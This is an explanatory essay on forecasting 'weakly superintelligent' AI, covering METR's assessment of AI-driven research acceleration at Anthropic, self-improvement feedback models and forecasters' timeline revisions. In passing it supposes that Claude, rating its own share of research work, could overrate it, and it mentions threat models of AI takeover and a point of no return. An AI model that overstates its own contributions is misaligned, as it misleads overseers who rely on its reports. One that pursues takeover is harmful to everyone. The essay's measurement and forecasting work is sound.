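The last row comes from a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which NPR (2026) covered in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The questions concerned voting logistics in October 2026. Misinforming one caller in seven would be unacceptable for an election office, though the test did not measure human officials. Error rates varied widely by product. About one answer in ten was wrong for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said the web interface gave comparable results.

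An unreleased model found the invariant subspace argument, whereas public chatbots made the voting errors. It is reasonable to infer that one system would have both the strength and the weakness, but nobody tested a single model on both tasks.

The graded definition requires a superhuman lead in at least two domains that draw on different abilities. Mathematics is one. A strong candidate for the other is running AI research experiments, since Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified one. If a model qualifies as weakly superintelligent because of this skill, a forecaster has to check immediately whether the same skill has started recursive self-improvement.

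### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best available check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa notes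 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of which models to include or how to model task difficulty, and those choices matter more.

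| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same approach with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, and that METR's team was not unanimous. The overall judgement of "about 2" is therefore based partly on other evidence.

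Most of that other evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The material METR saw but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered. Even full disclosure might not have settled the question, since much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

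METR is more tentative about the cause of the acceleration than about the pace. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

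All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the speedup might not extend to "messy" tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, has the same doubt about complex real-world work. This limitation matters less to the question of a self-improvement loop than it may seem, because much of AI research consists of tasks that a computer can grade.

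### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

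Anthropic's public position moved towards the threshold over several months. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 for the acceleration. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. By early November, Anthropic had said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

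In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also wrote, in a passage that Chan and Huamani quote, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

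Cotra goes further and argues that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, because METR's findings match the two conditions: the pace had about doubled, and AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing increase. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The match is close but not exact. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The policy also compares the present with the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, while METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. A strict reader could therefore say that Anthropic is just short of the threshold. But the threshold is meant to give early warning, since it requires only a plausible attribution to AI and counts what the company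 expects as well as what it observes. On that reading, the evidence favours Cotra.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to improve software for AI progress to double its pace. Progress in AI comes from larger training runs and from better software. If each supplied half of past progress, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If software supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

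Better software comes from labour and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments hasn't accelerated, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough final estimate is 10 times the labour. This is more like giving every researcher ten days of working time per calendar day than hiring ten times the staff, because ten people rarely do ten times the work of one.

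When Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean four hours of work for every hour on the clock, and judged a real gain of that size very unlikely. By October, Anthropic employees in informal emoji polls put the effect of the best internal model at about 12 times on average.

Cotra finds the agreement between 10 and 12 surprisingly good, but it is weaker support than it looks because the answer depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. The table shows the reverse calculation, which starts from a twelvefold gain in labour. This calculation assumes that software and training compute each supplied half of past progress, and it leaves out the fact that discoveries get harder to make.

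| Weight of labour in software research | Speedup of software research | Speedup of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.75 | 6.4 times | 3.7 times |

The poll result fits METR's main estimate if labour has a weight of about a half, and the lower all-developers figure if the weight is a quarter. So the poll can't show which estimate is right, even if employees judge their own productivity perfectly.

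### Whether AI caused the speedup

In another explanation of the acceleration, AI plays a much smaller part. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures of AI progress. It fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure and tested how well they predicted the results of later models, chiefly those up to six months ahead. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined mathematics score, and METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. Across these three, two straight lines best described progress, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

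One of the curves that fit less well was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as capability does in the simplest models of a self-sustaining loop. A pair of straight lines is more consistent with a one-time speedup from a new training method than with such a loop. Epoch AI adds that several accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the data don't rule out continuing acceleration.

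The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such work, though it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

nostalgebraist (2024) applied this history to METR's findings soon after they appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that dates from 2024. The doubling of pace in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's models roughly doubled too, but not until late 2025. Nobody had attributed the 2024 doubling to AI coding agents, because they were not good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. If AI assistance were a separate cause, one might expect the frontier's pace to have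 doubled twice, to four times the original, and it hasn't.

This is partly consistent with METR's account. METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025 and credits AI with keeping the pace high a year later. The two views make different predictions about OpenAI, whose staff also rely on AI. If AI help is now the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a second acceleration of its own, although unreleased models could hide it for a while.

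Another possibility is that progress jumped once rather than speeding up for good. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026 above its existing Opus models, scored far higher than its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that extra computing power might explain some of the jump, in which case the faster pace could fade. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest one step up at Mythos with no change in the trend, but that newer internal models also lie on the faster trend, which is evidence against a jump alone. A combination of the two is still possible, since a redrawing of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well.

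AI assistance probably now contributes substantially to Anthropic's progress, since METR saw far more evidence than its critics did and had no apparent reason to exaggerate. The 80% figure deserves much less confidence, because it is a guess based on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

### Feedback without a loop

If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, AI is improving AI, and the improved AI is speeding up further work. This is feedback, but it isn't a self-sustaining loop.

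Imagine that every 10% gain in AI software allows a further 5% gain through the help AI gives to researchers, that this produces another 2.5%, and so on. The total is 20%. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, but it doesn't run away, because each round of help is half the size of the one before. The general rule, if each round is a fraction s of the last, is

pace relative to no feedback = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

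| Pace relative to no feedback | Size of each round relative to the last (s) |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 1 or more |

Even the top of METR's confidence interval corresponds to feedback well below the critical value, and that generously assumes AI caused the whole speedup. But the table also assumes that the gains have had time to take full effect. If AI became useful to researchers only recently, later rounds of feedback are still to come, and the present pace understates the feedback's strength. This is the most important reason not to treat a doubled pace as reassuring.

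Anthropic was also hiring, and its training compute was growing, though no faster than before. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing (the condition f × r > 1), but METR's published assessment does not test whether that would happen.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. In his view, more capable models clearly provide much more research labour than he had thought. It is less clear how much extra research that labour can produce without more chips, and how much extra capability the research will bring. He concludes that whether progress accelerates by itself "could go either way".

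### Why skill at mathematics and code may carry over

The case for expecting a self-improvement loop starts from the fact that AI researchers spend most of their time writing code, running experiments, finding out why they failed and trying again. Anthropic compares this to Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is now automating the perspiration. A model could therefore speed up AI research without having brilliant ideas.

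There is direct evidence that coding skill helps with self-improvement. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Faster training code directly helps develop the next model, but engineers have already tuned the code for real training runs, so the speedup still available there is surely much less than 52 times. Claude has also become much better at coding tasks with the least clear specifications. It succeeded at about 26% of them in late 2025 and at 76% by May 2026.

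Models can now also handle whole pieces of research. In CORE-Bench, an AI gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. In March 2024, models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

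Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*, reports that Claude led 26% of the work, up from close to zero in February, with people giving high-level direction and supervising. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records of July 2026 and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-step scale. More than 90% of the work was rated as at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none as fully autonomous.

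Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is a weakness, because a model could overrate its own work or miss what people do away from their keyboards. But a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error, unless the rating standards changed during that time.

### What holds the carry-over back

AI's record in mathematics provides less evidence about research judgement than about other skills, because a mathematician can hand AI a famous problem that others have already identified as worth solving. An AI laboratory has to decide which of many possible experiments to run on its chips. Anthropic has some evidence of progress in research judgement. 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's research, reports that in records of real projects, the model's choice of next step beat the human's in 64% of comparisons. But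 choosing a good next step within a project is easier than choosing the project, and good steps can be wasted on a bad project. According to METR's report, which Chan and Huamani quote, AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Experiments also take time, however well they are planned. As Brinsa points out, faster preparation doesn't shorten the training run that follows, and a researcher can try many quick ideas without finding a useful one. This helps explain why the measured speedup is smaller for measures closer to the final product. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they used to, and its staff feel twelve times as productive, but its models improve about twice as fast.

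Computing power is the most disputed constraint. Some economists have expected a shortage of chips to cancel nearly all the benefit of extra AI labour. Davidson argues that METR's finding rules out this strong view, because research has already sped up about twofold without faster growth in computing power. The finding doesn't rule out a shortage that limits progress later, once AI labour is so plentiful that chips for experiments are the only scarce input. Davidson also mentions that some new algorithms may work only in larger models. If progress depends heavily on such algorithms, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would run out of algorithms it could use.

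According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early shortage, but it covers only that year, and Anthropic redacted the details. Even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which AI builds its successors unaided, computing power still determines the pace of development.

Evaluation may become harder as the other work becomes easier. People still review much of the code, so they become the bottleneck when Claude writes it faster than they can check it. A laboratory also has to know whether a new model is better than the old one, and FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer show that because a model at 97.6% has almost no room to improve. METR notes that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated too. Epoch AI observes that the measures showing acceleration are concentrated in mathematics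 and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model during training. Improvements in research judgement can't be checked this way because it may take months to learn whether a decision was wise.

These constraints can all weaken. AI could learn to review code reliably or to predict the result of an experiment without running it in full. For now, the constraints explain how a company can have superhuman help with mathematics and code while its overall pace only doubles. On present evidence, general models can have superhuman ability without a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement, but the separation is far less clear than it was in AlphaZero.

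### What would show that the category has ended

The period of weak superintelligence would end if progress kept speeding up and more people and chips could not explain the acceleration. Another major mathematical result or another single jump like the one at Mythos would not be enough. Even an index reading of 100%, with Claude leading every piece of research, would not show whether each improvement was making the next one faster.

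A better test is how long software takes to double in efficiency, which means halving the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If successive doublings took six, five and four months while a laboratory's staff and research computing stayed the same size, a self-improvement loop would almost certainly be under way. If each doubling took three months, progress would be very fast but there would be no loop. Real laboratories keep growing, so an evaluator would have to estimate how much of any shortening came from growth and subtract it. A long chip shortage, or an agreement among companies to stop expanding, would make the results much easier to interpret.

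The capability index could provide an earlier but rougher signal. dprkay uses a recent trend of 29 points a year, or 14.5 every six months. If a loop made each half-year's gain 20% larger than the last, the next two gains would be 17.4 and 20.9 points. After six months, the index would be only about 3 points above the steady trend, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models. After a year, it would be more than 9 points above. This works only if the index includes tests the best models can still fail.

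Someone who follows only public releases could keep calling a company's latest model weakly superintelligent for months after a self-improvement loop had started inside the company. METR dated Anthropic's models from the day most employees could use them, which can be well before the public can, and some models are never released.

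## How the definition changes timeline forecasts

Two forecasters who agree about everything AI will be able to do in each of the next thirty years can still give very different dates for weakly superintelligent AI if they disagree about how many domains it must be superhuman in.

### One set of beliefs, several dates

Suppose both forecasters use a strict standard for "superhuman", such as beating teams of specialists who have their usual software. Both give AI a 90% chance of meeting it in mathematical proof by the end of 2030, 80% in programming, 60% in medical diagnosis, 40% in contract drafting and 10% in running a business. The table shows what these invented chances imply, depending on how many domains the definition requires and whether success in one domain makes success in the others more likely.

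| Superhuman domains required | Chance if the domains are independent | Chance if they are perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99.6% | 90% |
| At least two | 93% | 80% |
| At least three | 64% | 60% |
| At least four | 22% | 40% |
| All five | 1.7% | 10% |

If the domains are independent, the chance that AI falls short in all five is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.4%, so the chance of at least one success is 99.6%. The chance of success in all five is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 1.7%. The chance of at least two, three or four successes is the sum of the chances of every combination with at least that many.

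Perfect correlation means that a single cause, such as the general pace of AI progress, determines the result in every domain. AI then masters the domains in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest. An AI that fails at proof also fails at the other four, so the chance of mastering at least one domain is the 90% for proof. An AI that can run a business can also do the other four, so the chance of mastering all five is the 10% for business. The gap between the loosest and strictest definitions shrinks from 98 percentage points to 80, while the expected number of superhuman domains stays at 2.8.

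Progress in different domains is probably partly correlated. Better chips and training methods help with all of them, but proof and programming are likely to advance together more closely than either does with running a business, because a computer can check the answers in both.

The median dates below follow if AI's chance of mastering each domain is the same every year from January 2027 and is consistent with the figures for 2030.

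| Superhuman domains required | Median date if independent | Median date if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| At least three | Early 2030 | Early 2030 |
| All five | 2054 | 2053 |

The dates in the 2050s depend heavily on assuming that the yearly chance stays constant. If AI progress speeds up, AI will become superhuman in the hardest domain sooner. But two forecasters who share every belief in this example could still give dates of 2027 and 2054 if they define "weakly superintelligent" differently.

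### A period instead of an arrival

Those dates cover only the first half of the definition, which is met when a system becomes superhuman in some domains. The second half, the absence of a self-sustaining loop, may not last. Weak superintelligence is therefore a period that begins when a system first has the required abilities and normally ends when a loop starts. It would also end if AI became superhuman in virtually all domains without a loop. If the loop starts first, the period never occurs.

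A forecaster therefore has to give the chance that the period occurs, when it would start and how long it would last. A simple model shows how these are related. Let a be the yearly rate at which the abilities tend to arrive and b the yearly rate for the loop, and suppose that the two are independent. Then

chance that the period occurs = a ÷ (a + b)

average time until it starts, if it occurs = 1 ÷ (a + b) years

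average length = 1 ÷ b years

If the abilities would take two years to arrive on average, a is 0.5. The results then depend on how soon the forecaster expects a recursive self-improvement loop.

| Average wait for a loop | Chance that the period occurs | Average time until it starts, if it occurs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 67% | 16 months | 4 years |
| 2 years | 50% | 12 months | 2 years |
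| 1 year | 33% | 8 months | 1 year |

Forecasters who expect recursive self-improvement earlier should expect a period of weak superintelligence to be less likely and shorter. They should also expect it to start sooner if it happens, because the superhuman abilities would have to arrive before recursive self-improvement does. News that AI research is speeding up makes most AI milestones more likely by any given date, but it can make weak superintelligence less likely to happen at all. If a forecaster puts its chance below 50%, their forecast has no median start date, because the period will more likely than not never happen. A survey with only a "when?" question would push such forecasters into answering something else.

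The model's weakest assumption is that the two dates are independent. The same advances bring both superhuman abilities and recursive self-improvement closer, so the dates would tend to move together.

Under a lenient definition, the weakly superintelligent period has already begun, and only its length is uncertain. Cotra writes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, in which case the period would end by late 2027. If progress doesn't accelerate by itself, which Davidson considers about as likely, the period could last for many years. A forecaster who considers both outcomes possible would be making a mistake by averaging them into a confident "about five years", since that may be one of the less likely lengths.

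### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project gives dates for defined milestones, so its forecasts are easier to compare than most. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its forecasters, revised their forecasts several times during 2026. The dates in the table are medians unless otherwise noted.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
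| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the authors | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the authors |

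*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. The group was extrapolating METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR had released a new version with a faster trend, and new models had kept up with that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the test score that he took to represent the Automated Coder milestone, though he kept the milestone's definition the same. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

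In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The method assumes that the extra speed, meaning the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, for a forecast of spring 2028.

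In the same calculation, uncertainty about the current uplift affects the date more than the choice of definition does. Requiring an uplift of 32 for an Automated Coder, the figure in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. Lowering the estimate of current uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, delays it by about two years.

The August update also clarified what the dates mean. The group's supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some forecasters had been assuming there would be none. They now forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It might develop more slowly. Chan and Huamani report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies agreed to pause and a Superhuman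 AI Researcher arrived in 2031, a 2027 forecast that assumed no slowdown would not have been wrong.

The biggest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take METR's findings to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. The group then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

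| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how much research AI performs | Late 2027 |
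| Extrapolation of how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The five methods give fairly similar dates, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be a temporary jump, most of the dates will be too early.

The November forecasts also vary by milestone within one group. The forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, yet their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Neither milestone marks the start of weak superintelligence, since a system can surpass people at mathematics and programming long before it can replace a research team. If fully automating AI research sets off a self-sustaining loop, the Superhuman AI Researcher comes closer to marking the end of weak superintelligence.

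Better definitions wouldn't remove every disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same milestone, data and model in April, and their median forecasts were still two years apart. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update: Uplift and Revenue* (2026), a reader noted that their forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI hadn't converged. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### Dates for different events

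*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines. These include the development of a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, the end of meaningful human involvement in AI research, a visible AI takeover and human extinction. Another is a "point of no return", after which human decisions can't, for practical purposes, change the outcome. This could come well before a visible takeover.

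Mowshowitz discusses several forecasts about different milestones. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. All three could be right, since a takeover might not require superintelligence in the strict sense. Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project's forecast and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also uses "superintelligence" for a system that can fully automate AI research, a much lower bar than the project's own "artificial superintelligence".

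One person's forecasts can also refer to different events. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs Kokotajlo's medians as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020. The first two figures are rough conversions of the chance he gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The third comes from his statement that there was about a 50% chance of the point of no return by 2030. Kokotajlo probably came to expect faster progress in 2020, but some of the apparent twenty-year change may come from the switch to an earlier event.

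### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question with a confusingly similar name. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when developers will announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people in typed conversation;
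- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten of these exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

"Weakly general" refers to a modest standard of generality and doesn't require superhuman ability, so a system could be weakly superintelligent without being weakly general. A model that settled a famous mathematical problem but had never learned the Atari game might be an example.

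The question was still open in October 2026. According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February that leading models had already met several of the criteria. The date now depends on the remaining criteria, just as the date for all five domains depended mostly on running a business. Some of the difficulty has little to do with the models' ability. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, companies have little commercial reason to train a general model on one old game, and nobody can easily confirm that a model trained on much of the internet saw fewer than ten SAT exams.

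This helps explain how the forecast could move later while AI was improving rapidly. In February 2025 the median was 2026. In June 2026 Metaculus showed a median of June 23, 2028, and from July to October it showed September 3, 2027. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before September 23, 2026. That date had passed by October, so either some forecasts were out of date or some forecasters thought a qualifying system already existed.

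A harder question on the same site is about the first "general" AI, which must pass a longer, more adversarial Turing test and be able to assemble a model car, among other criteria. The median in October was November 8, 2030, more than three years after the median for weakly general AI. A third question is about how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, with a median of 28.1 months. Adding this to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. That order makes little sense if a superintelligence has to be general. Adding medians from different questions is unreliable, though, and only 357 people had answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

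### Two survey answers 69 years apart

Wording has an even larger effect in surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The AI Futures Project notes that the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

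This order is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap. Perhaps "every task" made people think of separate pieces of work, while "every occupation" made them picture the whole job of a surgeon or a priest. The researchers had no single stable forecast behind both answers. Their answers also changed depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

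The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its medians moved from 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 version to 2047 and 2116 a year later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The gap between 2047 and 2030 doesn't measure how much opinion changed, because the two forecasts came from different people and used different definitions.

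A person asked about weak superintelligence could make the same mistake. They may take "superhuman at mathematics" to mean solving set problems, but "better than any mathematician" to mean choosing the problems, supervising students and judging what matters. A question should specify which of these abilities it covers.

### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for broad timelines. He thinks people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, rather than choose between a short timeline and a long one, and make plans that take the whole range seriously.

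Lifland's record supports this advice. In December 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. Eleven months later, Lifland thought a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. A narrower forecast centred on 2032 would have given this almost no chance. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, widened his range in August because he thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident. He lowered it to 60%.

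For planning, the width of the forecast range often matters more than its median. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback in case it takes longer. Someone who looked only at a median of 2032 might prepare for neither possibility.

But a range can also be wide because forecasters are predicting different events. If half of a group predicts when AI will automate AI research and the other half predicts when it will automate every job, their combined forecast will cover many decades even if they agree about the future. Agreeing on a definition would narrow the range without any new evidence, and Ord's advice applies best to the uncertainty that remains.

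For weak superintelligence, much of that uncertainty is about when the period will end. A forecaster could be almost sure that it has begun and still have to allow for it lasting anywhere from a few months to several decades.

### A question that someone could settle

The sample question below turns the graded definition into something forecasters could bet on. Its numbers are conventions that a question writer could change.

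**Will a weakly superintelligent AI system exist on December 31, 2027?** The answer is yes if one system meets all of these conditions:

- **Domains.** It is superhuman in at least two, but not all, of five domains: mathematical proof, programming, medical diagnosis, contract drafting and running a business.
- **Comparison group.** It competes with ten leading specialists in each domain. They work alone, have one day for each task and may use any software released before 2023.
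- **Evidence.** An outside organisation sets at least 100 unpublished tasks in each domain. The system's average score must be at least ten points out of 100 above the specialists' average, even after the testers subtract two standard errors from its lead. In mathematics, the system also passes if it finds a formally checked solution to a problem that has been open for at least twenty years.
- **Other work.** It does at least as well as an unskilled person at most tasks on a broad test of everyday office work.
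- **No loop.** Within the previous six months, evaluators with internal data have checked every leading AI company. A loop is under way if each of a company's last three doublings of software efficiency took less time than the one before, after the evaluators subtract the estimated effect of growth in staff and chips. If they can't get the data, the question closes without an answer.

Forecasters should also give the chance that a recursive self-improvement loop starts before any system qualifies, and the expected time from the first qualifying system to a loop. Without these figures, an answer of "no" could mean either that AI had fallen short of expectations or that the weakly superintelligent period had begun and ended before the end of 2027.

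The one-day limit keeps the test affordable, but it favours AI in work that rewards speed. It is also a poor fit for running a business. Real business decisions can take years to prove right or wrong, so testers would have to use short simulations.

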